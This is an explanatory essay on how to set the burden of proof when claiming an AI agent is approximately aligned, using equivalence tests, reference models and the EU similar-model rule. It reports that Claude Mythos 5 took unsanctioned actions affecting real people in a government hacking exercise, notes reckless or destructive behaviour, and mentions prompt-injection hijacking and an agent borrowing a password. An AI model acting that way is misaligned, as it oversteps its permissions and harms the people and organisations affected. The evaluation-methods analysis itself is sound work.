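# Setting the burden of proof for showing that an AI agent is approximately aligned

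## What does it mean to claim that an agent is close enough to aligned?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages or browsing the web. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. An agent is aligned to the degree that it acts as the people responsible for it intend. People disagree about whose intentions should count, but they agree that many actions are misconduct, such as deleting data that nobody asked the agent to delete or reporting work it never did.

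An alignment evaluation tests for such misconduct by putting the agent into situations where it could misbehave and recording how often it does. A large developer may do this on a big scale before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published with the model, describes simulated conversations, probes of the model's internal workings, a review of its training data and tens of thousands of test transcripts, hundreds of which experts read themselves.

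A count of failures is hard to interpret without a comparison. Four failures in a hundred might be alarming or excellent, depending on whether the agent's predecessor failed two or twenty times. Evaluators therefore need a reference standard to compare the agent's behaviour with, such as an earlier model, a careful human in the same job, a written specification or an ideal policy.

Nobody who builds these agents claims that they are perfectly aligned, and the evidence would contradict such a claim. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of those runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Two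 months before the institute reported this, Anthropic had acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals.

Even a spotless record would not prove that an agent is perfectly aligned. In the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens points out that no study can show a difference to be exactly zero, because results always vary a little by chance. Tests also miss problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit barely covers very long tasks or several agents working together, and that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, caught the recent incidents. In a later statement about the incidents, Anthropic called this "unsettled science".

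Developers' actual claims are more modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", but does not claim that there is none. Other claims are comparisons. The June card rated Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour, and in July Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties". In practice, then, the claim to examine is that an agent is close to aligned.

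### The parts of a complete claim

The claim "the new agent behaves about as well as the last model" is so vague that two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether it is true.

The claim that a model behaves "as well as the last model" is ambiguous without a specified measure. On Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed less misaligned behaviour overall than Mythos 5. It was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, so whether it behaves "as well" depends on which measure the speaker has in mind. The choice of reference model matters just as much. On the same audit, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, so whether it improved on "the last model" depends on which model that means.

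The range of situations can matter more than both. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of the same model, in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately in 94% of them with the standing instructions that the company's consumer app adds, and in 60% without those instructions. A claim about "the agent" that does not specify the setting could refer to either result.

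A claim that an agent is approximately aligned needs a tolerance margin, which is the largest departure from alignment that still counts as close enough. Someone has to set this margin before seeing the data, since almost any result looks close to a person who picks the margin afterwards. Readers also need to know the error rate, which is how often this way of testing would lead evaluators to call an agent close enough when it is outside the margin.

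With those gaps filled, the sentence might become:

> On tasks sampled at random from last quarter's coding and customer-support logs, under the standard production instructions, the new agent's rate of unauthorised actions is within 5 percentage points of the previous release's. If the true gap were 5 points or more, our procedure would lead us to make this claim at most one time in twenty.

The numbers are only illustrative, and a 5-point margin would be far too loose for some kinds of misconduct. But a critic can now dispute the margin or the choice of logs, and everyone knows what result would count against the claim. In this sense, an agent is approximately aligned if it departs from a stated reference standard by less than a stated margin, on a stated measure and range of situations. The error rate describes the evidence for that claim rather than the agent.

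### The statistical vocabulary

A sample of test scenarios gives only an estimate of an agent's failure rate, and chance will have pushed that estimate up or down. Statistical tests allow for this. They start from a null hypothesis, which the researcher presumes true until the data count strongly enough against it. In the usual textbook comparison, the null hypothesis is that the new agent and the reference fail equally often.

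The p-value measures how well the data fit that presumption. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of getting data at least as far from the prediction as the observed data, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Those other assumptions include that sampling was random and that nobody cherry-picked among analyses. By convention, researchers call a difference "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A p-value of 0.40 does not mean a 40% chance that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation already assumes that it is true.

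A confidence interval is usually more informative because it gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the assumptions hold, 90% of the 90% intervals computed over many studies will contain the true difference, but this does not mean that any particular interval has a 90% chance of containing it.

Researchers commit a type I error when they reject a null hypothesis that is true, and a type II error when they fail to reject one that is false. They choose the maximum probability of a type I error in advance, commonly 5%. The probability of a type II error depends on how many cases they test, how noisy the measurements are and how large the true difference is. Power is one minus that probability. It is the chance, before the study begins, that the test will reject the null hypothesis if a particular alternative is true.

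### Why "no significant difference" does not show sameness

Suppose evaluators put a new agent and its predecessor through the same 100 scenarios. Both agents pass or both fail on 93 of them. Only the new agent fails on another 4, and only the old agent fails on the remaining 3, so the new agent's failure rate is 1 percentage point higher.

This difference is not statistically significant. Seven cases cannot split more evenly than four to three, so the standard exact test gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible. This result does not show that the agents behave the same.

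Now work out the confidence interval. Score each scenario +1 if only the new agent fails, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.01, which is the 1-point difference. The standard deviation of the scores is about 0.266, and dividing by the square root of 100 gives a standard error (the typical size of the luck) of about 2.66 percentage points. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate:

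$$1 \pm 1.645 \times 2.66 \approx -3.4 \text{ to } +5.4 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The data are compatible with the new agent being somewhat better than the old one, and also with it failing in one more scenario out of every twenty. Greenland and colleagues point out that even a p-value of 1 leaves many other hypotheses highly consistent with the data, so no p-value can establish that there is no association.

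This study could easily miss a real difference between the two agents. Suppose the new agent is 5 points worse because it alone fails on 7% of scenarios and the old agent alone fails on 2%. With 100 scenarios, the exact test will find a significant difference only about one time in four. The rest of the time, the evaluators will find "no significant difference" even though the old agent is clearly better.

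A non-significant difference is easier to get with less testing. If the evaluators had run only 20 scenarios, and the new agent alone had failed 5 of them while the old agent alone had failed none, the observed gap would be 25 points. The p-value would be 0.0625, which is not significant. An unreliable grader also makes a real gap harder to detect, because it adds random errors. If "no significant difference" counted as proof of closeness, a developer would have the best chance of passing by running a small evaluation with an unreliable grader.

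*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding, a dangerous bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. That gave them a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. They had found no evidence of a difference, but to show that no important difference existed, they would have needed an interval narrow enough to exclude one.

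The mistake persists despite many warnings. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, still count it among the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. It appears in about half of research papers and conference presentations, according to the University of Oxford's summary of their paper. Training helps only partly. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found misunderstandings of these tools even among people with advanced statistical education.

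AI developers reason this way too, sometimes harmlessly. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions hidden in material they would see while using a computer. It succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. Anthropic called the models comparable because noise could explain the difference. That conclusion may well be right, but a better reason for it is that both rates are tiny, so they are unlikely to differ by much on the test's 14 scenarios.

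In the self-harm conversations, the figure was 60% for Fable 5.1 and 54% for Mythos 5, each with a margin of error of 14 points. Noise could also explain this difference, but if the two errors are independent, the gap is 6 points give or take about 20, so the new model could be much better or more than 10 points worse. These two percentages add very little to Anthropic's other grounds for calling overall performance in this area comparable, which included short-exchange tests and expert review.

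### Reversing the presumption

An equivalence test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance margin in one direction or the other. Evaluators may declare the agent close enough only if the data are strong evidence against that hypothesis. A non-inferiority test is the one-sided version, for evaluators who mind only if the agent is worse. *Why use an equivalence test?*, a guide from the statistics software company Minitab, describes reversing the presumption as placing the burden of proof on equivalence. Whether developers should bear that burden for safety claims is a separate question.

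Pharmaceutical researchers developed the method for drug trials from the 1970s onwards, because they often need to show that a new treatment works about as well as an existing one rather than better.

The reversal changes which error rate the evaluators control. The dangerous error is false assurance, which means declaring an agent close enough when it is not. People who treat "no significant difference" as proof of closeness make this error whenever their test misses a real gap, and the 5% convention does not limit how often that happens. In the imagined case above, it happened about three times in four. In an equivalence test, false assurance is the type I error, so the evaluators set its maximum rate before they start. The type II error is false rejection, which means failing to declare an agent close enough when it is. Power is the probability of passing an agent that is within the margin.

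With the 5-point margin from the rewritten claim, the interval for the 100 scenarios reaches +5.4, so the evaluators cannot rule out a gap of 5 points, and the presumption of an unacceptable difference stands. They have not shown that the new agent is worse either, so they should report the result as inconclusive. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 conference paper that urges people who evaluate language models to use equivalence tests, reports three real comparisons on a 198-question benchmark that were all inconclusive under a margin fixed beforehand.

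More data can resolve such a case even if the observed difference stays the same. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, two groups of people differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale, and the researchers regard anything under half a point as too small to matter. With 15 people in each group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35, and the equivalence test fails. With 200 in each group, it runs from −0.498 to −0.142, just inside the margin, and the test passes. The larger study also finds a statistically significant difference between the groups. The two results are consistent because the groups do differ, but by less than the researchers care about. An agent can differ from its predecessor in the same way.

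## What should the agent be compared with?

An equivalence test measures how far an agent departs from a reference standard, but it cannot show whether the standard is good. An agent can pass with a tight margin and plenty of data and still behave badly if the reference does. For each reference, evaluators therefore need to know what they can measure against it, who can observe it, and how it could be wrong.

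### An ideal reward function

The most demanding comparison is with an ideal agent that always does what the people responsible for it would want. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from numerical rewards, researchers express this ideal as a reward function, which scores every situation the agent could be in. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its value from a given starting situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards usually counting for less.

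Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use these ideas to define approximate alignment. Call the human's reward function R, and the agent's policy π. The agent is "ε-value aligned" (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if

$$V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every situation } s,$$

where the first term is the value of the best possible policy and the second is the value of the agent's policy, both scored by the human's reward function. So ε is a tolerance margin in units of reward. In one of their examples, a simulated robot on a small grid earns 50 points for reaching a green goal, loses 1 for each white square it crosses and loses 50 for each square of water. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, a margin of 5 would let the robot take a detour of five squares but not step into the water.

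This definition covers every situation, so it is stricter than a claim about an average failure rate. An agent that behaves perfectly in 999 starting situations and disastrously in one could have a low average failure rate, but it would not be ε-value aligned.

Brown and colleagues want a driving test for robots that uses the fewest questions needed to separate aligned agents from misaligned ones. They cap both the rate at which misaligned agents pass and the rate at which aligned agents fail.

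The proofs need two assumptions. The first is that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks an action that maximises some reward function of its own. The second is that the robot's and the human's reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, such as the colours of the squares. A short list of weights then describes the robot's values, and every answer it gives narrows the range of possible weights. If it prefers a route over a white square to an otherwise identical route over water, it must put a higher weight on white than on water. The tester works out in advance which inequalities between weights would guarantee that whatever is best by the robot's weights is also best for the human, and asks only enough questions to check them. On the small grid, two questions about preferred routes are enough to prove exact alignment for any robot that meets the assumptions.

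For approximate alignment, the tester can leave out questions where the two options differ by less than ε, so that a robot does not fail over near-ties. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. When a computer program with known preferences took the human's place, their best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them had only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

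These proofs are hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. Nobody can read a list of reward weights out of such an agent, and its stated preferences may not match what it does. Evaluators mostly see its actions, and Brown and colleagues show that actions alone can never verify exact alignment, because the agent might act differently the next time it meets the same situation. The proofs also rely heavily on the rationality assumption, which allows the tester to extrapolate from a few answers to every situation. A tester has little basis for extrapolating that far when an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its standing instructions, as Claude Fable 5.1's did in the self-harm conversations.

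The ideal is also hard to observe. People cannot write down a complete reward function for their values, so researchers have to infer one from people's choices, and if they inferred it incorrectly, they would verify the agent against the wrong values. The definition clarifies what "close to aligned" means, but evaluators need something easier to observe in order to measure it.

### A written specification

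One option is to compare the agent with its developer's written description of how it should behave. Developers who sign up to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must give the regulator such a description. The chapter is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The description must cover which principles the model should follow, how it should rank them when they conflict, which topics it should refuse and what standing instructions it receives.

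Evaluators can test whether the agent breaks the specification in fewer than a fixed share of tasks, such as one in a hundred. They do not need to run a second agent for comparison, and anyone with the specification and the transcripts can repeat the count.

However, graders have to interpret the text. Suppose a specification tells the agent to finish the user's task and stay within its permissions, and the agent borrows a colleague's password to finish on time. Most graders would call that a violation. They might disagree with each other if the agent instead used a shared folder that nobody had told it to avoid. Evaluators should have several people grade the same transcripts separately, because a violation rate means little if the graders often disagree.

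The developer who builds the agent also writes the specification it is compared with. If an agent often emails strangers without asking, and the next version of the specification permits this, the agent's compliance will improve even though its behaviour has not changed. Anyone claiming that an agent is approximately aligned should therefore name the version they used and keep to it. Even then, an agent can comply perfectly and still cause harm if the specification allows harmful actions or fails to mention them.

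### Human professionals

Careful professionals know many unwritten rules. For example, an experienced system administrator will ask before deleting a folder that looks unused. Evaluators can give professionals and the agent the same tasks and compare what they do.

But professionals disagree with one another, so evaluators first need to measure how often. They can ask several people to work through the same cases separately, then calculate how often any two choose the same action. If any two administrators agree in 80% of cases, an agent that matches them in 78% of cases agrees about as often as another colleague would. If the administrators agree in 99% of cases, the same agent is an outlier.

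The best-developed methods for this come from research on annotation, in which people label texts or images. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a test for when a language model can replace a human annotator. The test sets aside one annotator, say Alice, and scores how well her label and the model's label for each item match the remaining annotators' labels. It then calculates how often the model does at least as well as Alice and how often Alice does at least as well as the model, with ties counting towards both figures.

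The null hypothesis is that the model's figure is lower than Alice's by the tolerance margin or more, so this is a non-inferiority test. The researchers repeat it with each annotator in Alice's place and correct for the number of tests. They accept the model if it passes against at least half the annotators. They recommend labelling 50 to 100 items.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The results depended on what the annotators were judging. On images of skin lesions, every model they tried passed for questions about colour, but the models did poorly on questions about shape.

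They set the margin at 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. Expert labels cost more, so a cheaper substitute is worth using even if it is somewhat worse. That makes sense when the goal is to save money on labelling, but it would be a strange rule for judging an agent's misconduct, because it would give the agent the most leeway in the jobs that need the most skill.

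Other researchers base the margin on how much the humans differ from one another. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets it at a fraction, such as half, of the difference in agreement between one group of human annotators and another. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) replace one human label on each item with the model's label and test whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. Their default margin is 10% of the disagreement among the humans. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so the panel with the model must score at least 0.56 if the humans score 0.60, and at least 0.89 if they score 0.90. With the default prompts, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed.

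A margin that grows with disagreement can become too generous. When professionals barely agree, they do not provide a standard for judging an agent. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that chose labels at random began to pass when the humans' agreement fell below 0.1. They advise against using the test unless agreement is at least 0.2.

Even a group that agrees can be wrong. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who split into a larger and a smaller camp, and a model that followed the larger camp usually passed the test. They also acknowledge that bias shared by the humans and the model is a problem for every test that relies on human labels.

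Matching the average person is an even weaker standard. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proves that under certain conditions a language model can predict people's average response about as well as possible, but excludes safety-critical uses. An agent could match professionals on average and still make some decisions far worse than any of theirs.

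These studies compare labels or survey-style responses. To compare agents with people at work, evaluators would have to give professionals the same tools, information and time pressure as the agents, which costs much more. Agents might also do more harm than people with the same error rate, because a hundred copies of one agent can all make the same mistake on the same day, which rarely happens with a hundred administrators.

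### An earlier accepted model

An earlier model is the easiest reference to use. The developer can run the old and new models through the same scenarios and compare how often each fails. Outsiders can repeat the comparison as long as the old model remains available.

But matching a flawed model only shows that a new model is equally flawed. A successor with exactly the same tendencies as Claude Mythos 5 would pass any equivalence test against it, and would still take unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of runs like those in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise.

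*Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that showing a new treatment is equivalent to an old one supports the new treatment only if there is already good evidence for the old one. Likewise, developers need independent evidence that the earlier model behaves acceptably before they use it as a reference.

### The EU rule for similar models

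Appendix 2 of the European Commission's chapter lets a developer skip some safety work on a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, meaning each large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. One such risk is that people lose control of a model, for example because it is misaligned.

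A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or if it has been through the full risk assessment, with acceptable results and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

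1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. On quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

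The benchmark condition looks like a non-inferiority test in which a lower score counts as safer, but the chapter does not say how small "negligible" is. The phrase also conflates a tolerance margin, which is how much higher the new model's true score may be, with a margin of error, which is how far chance may have moved the measured score. A noisier benchmark has a larger margin of error, which a developer could mistake for a larger tolerance. The chapter tells developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but it does not give a number for that either. It also lets them disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.

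Developers may not find a number elsewhere. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, turns Appendix 2 into sample company policy. It repeats the wording about a negligible margin of error without specifying how large the margin should be.

For alignment, the condition about known differences matters more than the benchmarks, because misalignment is about what a model tends to do and the benchmarks measure only what it can do. A less capable model may misbehave more often. Yet a developer meets the condition by knowing of no worrying difference in tendencies, and a developer who runs fewer tests will know of fewer differences. This is close to treating "no significant difference" as proof of sameness. The chapter's instruction to allow for uncertainty helps, but the developer still doesn't have to rule out a difference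 of any stated size.

If the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to arrange independent evaluations of that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. The developer may also not have to publish a summary of the model's safety report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the routine six-monthly update to that report. The developer must still justify the comparison to the AI Office and determine that the risks are acceptable. But the main exemptions remove the outside scrutiny most likely to expose a mistaken claim of similarity.

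A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer of the new model then has six months to find another safe reference model or complete all the work they skipped. This rule does not by itself require the developer to withdraw the new model in the meantime.

### How small steps add up

Comparing each model with the one before it also allows small declines to accumulate. Suppose the original model takes unauthorised actions in 2% of tasks, and each new model is 0.8 percentage points worse than its predecessor. If the margin is 1 point, every new model correctly passes, but after ten generations the rate of unauthorised actions is 10%. With this margin, performance can decline by up to 10 points over ten generations even if every test result is correct.

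Such a decline is not inevitable. If each generation were equally likely to be 1 point better or 1 point worse, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical net change after ten generations would be about 3 points in either direction. The danger is a steady push towards worse alignment. Developers choose between candidate models partly on ability, speed and cost, and a small loss of alignment within the margin does not count against a candidate. Over many releases, those choices could favour models that use up most of the margin.

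Drug researchers use the term "biocreep" for a cycle in which a slightly worse treatment becomes the standard for the next round of trials (Gladstone and Vach, 2014). In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach tested how well the margins that trialists choose would keep out worse treatments by simulating each of 174 non-inferiority trials 10,000 times. In their middle scenario, 69% of the new treatments were truly worse than the old ones. On average, 52% of the treatments that passed were still worse. Some would have been only trivially worse, and the researchers had to assume how good the new treatments were. The result shows that typical margins let many worse treatments through, but not that medicine has actually declined.

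*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes how four successive trials, each comparing a new treatment with the previous one, could end with a treatment 40% less effective than the original. Poorly run trials make this more likely. If 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups receive more similar care, and the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An AI evaluation could go wrong in the same way if both models ran behind a safety filter that blocked most of their bad actions.

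For medical devices in the United States, the standard of comparison can drift in a different way. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can sell a new device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The predicate may itself have been compared with an even older device to reach the market, and some chains go back to products sold before the device law of 1976. DePuy used this route for its ASR XL artificial hip, which had a metal ball in a metal cup, and recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

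Biocreep gradually reduces a single quantity, such as a cure rate. In a chain of devices, the design and materials also change, so the latest product may fail in ways that the first one could not. AI models change in kind too, so an agent that works for days with access to a company's email can cause harms that would never have shown up in tests of the chatbot it was developed from.

### Does a fixed reference stop the drift?

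One remedy is to keep comparing new products with the original. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing margins at least partly on the trials that first compared the reference drug with a placebo. For AI, a developer could keep the first accepted model and test every successor against it. In the example above, the first successor would be 0.8 points worse than the original and should pass, but the second would be 1.6 points worse and should fail. A model that was a full point worse than the original should never pass, however many generations separated them.

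This remedy has practical drawbacks. The developer has to keep the original model usable so that it can be retested when the tasks or graders change, because its old scores will no longer be comparable. The original may also be unable to attempt newer tasks. A model that cannot use a file system will never delete the wrong file, so its clean record is no guide to how an agent that can use one ought to behave.

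A fixed reference also protects only the original level of behaviour. Suppose the fifth generation cuts unauthorised actions from 2% to 0.5%. The sixth could go back up to 2.9% and still be within one percentage point of the original. Requiring each new model to pass against both the original and its immediate predecessor would catch this. Neither comparison will reveal whether the original was poor, so evaluators also need a ceiling that does not depend on any earlier model, such as a maximum failure rate of 2%.

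It is unclear whether the EU chapter prevents chains, because Appendix 2 does not expressly settle the matter. Suppose model B qualifies as similar to model A, and B's developer uses the exemptions. B can serve as the reference for model C only if it has completed the "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". The six-month rule in the European Commission's text refers to completing "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process, which suggests that B has not completed it. On this reading, the developer must compare C with A or another fully assessed model. However, the exemption from outside evaluation is part of the rules for the process, so a developer could argue that B completed everything the process required.

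The stricter reading fits the wording better, and it would prevent a chain of models that had all used the exemptions. The reference could still change, because every fully assessed model can become a new one. The main limit on drift would then be the level of risk the developer accepts in each full assessment, which works only if the developer does not relax it over time. A chain could also start from a model that never went through the full assessment, since models already on the market in July 2025 can qualify without it, much as devices sold before 1976 can under 510(k).

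The EU text is stricter than 510(k) about references that turn out to be bad. A device cleared under 510(k) does not automatically lose its clearance when its predicate is recalled, whereas the EU's six-month rule requires the developer to find a new reference or do the missing work. But the new reference can be closely related to the failed one, provided that nobody yet has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If the two models share a flaw that evaluators have found in only one of them, comparing the agent with the new reference will not reveal it.

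## How is an equivalence test carried out?

The standard procedure is to run two one-sided tests. It comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that patients absorb about as much of the active ingredient from the new tablet as from the original. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared ways of proving this and favoured the two one-sided tests. Researchers now use the same procedure to compare language models.

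### Two tests for one claim

Let δ (the Greek letter delta) be the true difference in failure rates, new agent minus reference, so that a positive δ means the new agent is worse. Let m be the tolerance margin. The evaluators then take four steps:

1. They fix m before they see any results. How large it should be is a separate question.
2. They write down two null hypotheses. One is that the new agent is worse by the margin or more (δ ≥ m). The other is that it is better by the margin or more (δ ≤ −m).
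3. They test each hypothesis at level α (alpha), the highest acceptable probability of rejecting it if it is true. The usual choice is 5%.
4. They declare the agent equivalent to the reference only if they reject both hypotheses.

If the evaluators reject both the hypothesis that the true difference is at least m and the hypothesis that it is at most −m, they can conclude that it lies between −m and m. Failing to reject one of these hypotheses does not show that the agents differ by that much.

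Each test measures how far the observed difference, d, is from one edge of the margin, in standard errors (SE):

$$z_{\text{worse}} = \frac{m - d}{SE}, \qquad z_{\text{better}} = \frac{d + m}{SE}.$$

When α is 5%, both numbers must be at least 1.645, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by that many standard errors only 5% of the time. The overall p-value is the larger of the two p-values. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers usually report only the larger one, because if that test passes, the other must pass too.

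Evaluators can test both conditions at once by computing the 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies inside the margin. This works because the first condition is the same as d + 1.645 × SE ≤ m, the second is the same as d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −m, and the left-hand sides of these inequalities are the ends of the interval.

A 90% interval corresponds to two tests at 5%, because it leaves out 5% at each end and each end corresponds to one of the tests. It may look lax to readers who are used to 95%, but requiring a 95% interval to fit inside the margin would mean running both tests at 2.5%. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, warn that 5% tests do not match 90% intervals in general. They match here because the interval leaves out the same share at both ends. If a 90% interval left out 8% at one end and 2% at the other, one of the tests would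 have an error rate of 8%.

The procedure also works for measures other than differences in pass rates. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) applies it to translation scores out of 100, with a margin of 3 points. The margin can also be a ratio. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning*, which is about whether medical models treat groups of patients alike, the two null hypotheses are that one group's risk is at most 0.80 times as high as the other's and that it is at least 1.25 times as high.

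### A worked example

Suppose evaluators test a new agent and its reference on the same 2,500 scenarios and set an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. Only the new agent fails on 90 scenarios, only the reference fails on 75, and both pass or both fail on the other 2,335. The discordance rate, the share of scenarios where one agent passes and the other fails, is 165 in 2,500, or 6.6%.

The new agent's failure rate is 15 in 2,500 higher, which is 0.6 points. Scoring each scenario +1, −1 or 0, as in the earlier example with 100 scenarios, gives a standard deviation of about 0.257. Dividing by the square root of 2,500 gives a standard error of about 0.51 points. The two tests come out as follows:

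$$z_{\text{worse}} = \frac{2 - 0.6}{0.51} \approx 2.7, \qquad z_{\text{better}} = \frac{0.6 + 2}{0.51} \approx 5.1.$$

Both test statistics exceed 1.645, so the agent passes. The larger p-value is about 0.003. The 90% confidence interval gives the same result because its range, about −0.2 to 1.4 points, lies inside the margin.

With a margin of 1 point, the agent would fail. The evaluators could still rule out that it is at least a point better than the reference, but the test for whether it is at least a point worse would give a z of only 0.8 and a p-value of about 0.22. The interval extends to 1.4 points worse, so the agent could easily fall outside the margin.

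The ordinary test for a difference gives a p-value of about 0.28 on these data, which is not significant. The test does not use the margin, so the p-value is the same for any margin.

The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin in real comparisons too. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as maths tutors, reports that success rates in two experimental conditions differed by 2.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 6.2. This result shows equivalence at a margin of 10 points but not at 5.

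The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent. Suppose the 2,500 scenarios are really 250 stories, each in ten wordings. An agent that fails one wording will probably fail several of the others, so the data contain much less information than 2,500 separate stories would. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, show that ignoring such clusters can make intervals too narrow and produce too many false positives. In this equivalence test, a false positive means concluding that an agent is approximately aligned when it is not. They correct for the clusters by calculating the standard error from the variation between them.

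The calculation also relies on the normal curve, which is a poor approximation when the agents rarely disagree. Nam (1997), in *Establishing equivalence of two treatments and sample size requirements in matched-pairs design*, found that a simple test of this kind for paired data declares equivalence too often. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, offers a method designed for pairs. Tango's method barely changes the result when the agents disagree on 165 scenarios, moving the p-value from 0.003 to 0.004. In the earlier example, with seven disagreements in 100 scenarios, it raises the top of the interval from 5.4 to about 6.1 points.

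### Why running two tests needs no correction

Researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. If evaluators test for 20 unrelated kinds of misconduct at the 5% level and announce a problem when any test is significant, they will announce one about 64% of the time even if there is no problem.

An equivalence test requires both tests to succeed, so the second test does not increase the chance of false assurance. Suppose the new agent is truly 2 points worse, which is just enough to be unacceptable. The evaluators can give false assurance only if they reject the hypothesis that it is at least 2 points worse, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to reject the other hypothesis too cannot raise that probability. The same reasoning applies to the other test if the agent is truly 2 points better. Since the agent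 cannot be both 2 points worse and 2 points better, the probability of false assurance never exceeds 5%.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. In a union-intersection test, by contrast, one success is enough. Berger and Senn (2014) discuss the confusion between the two in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, where Berger explains that only union-intersection tests need stricter individual tests. A developer who reruns an evaluation until the agent passes also needs to correct for the repeated attempts, because a single pass would be enough for the claim.

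Schuirmann's calculations confirm that the error rate never exceeds the chosen level. In imprecise studies it is far below that level, because almost nothing passes. Other statisticians saw this as a waste of power, and Hauck and Anderson proposed a test whose p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values. Schuirmann objected with a hypothetical study whose one-sided p-values are 0.44 and 0.40. The study comes nowhere near ruling out an unacceptable difference in either direction, and the two one-sided tests give an overall p-value of 0.44. Hauck and Anderson's test gives 0.04, so the products would pass as equivalent. A rule like this would make it much easier for a developer with a small, noisy evaluation to pass.

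### When only "worse" matters

A non-inferiority test is enough for the many kinds of misconduct where nobody would object if the new agent did better than the reference. It drops the second null hypothesis, so the agent passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin. In the example with 2,500 scenarios, the agent still passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1, because the upper end is between the two.

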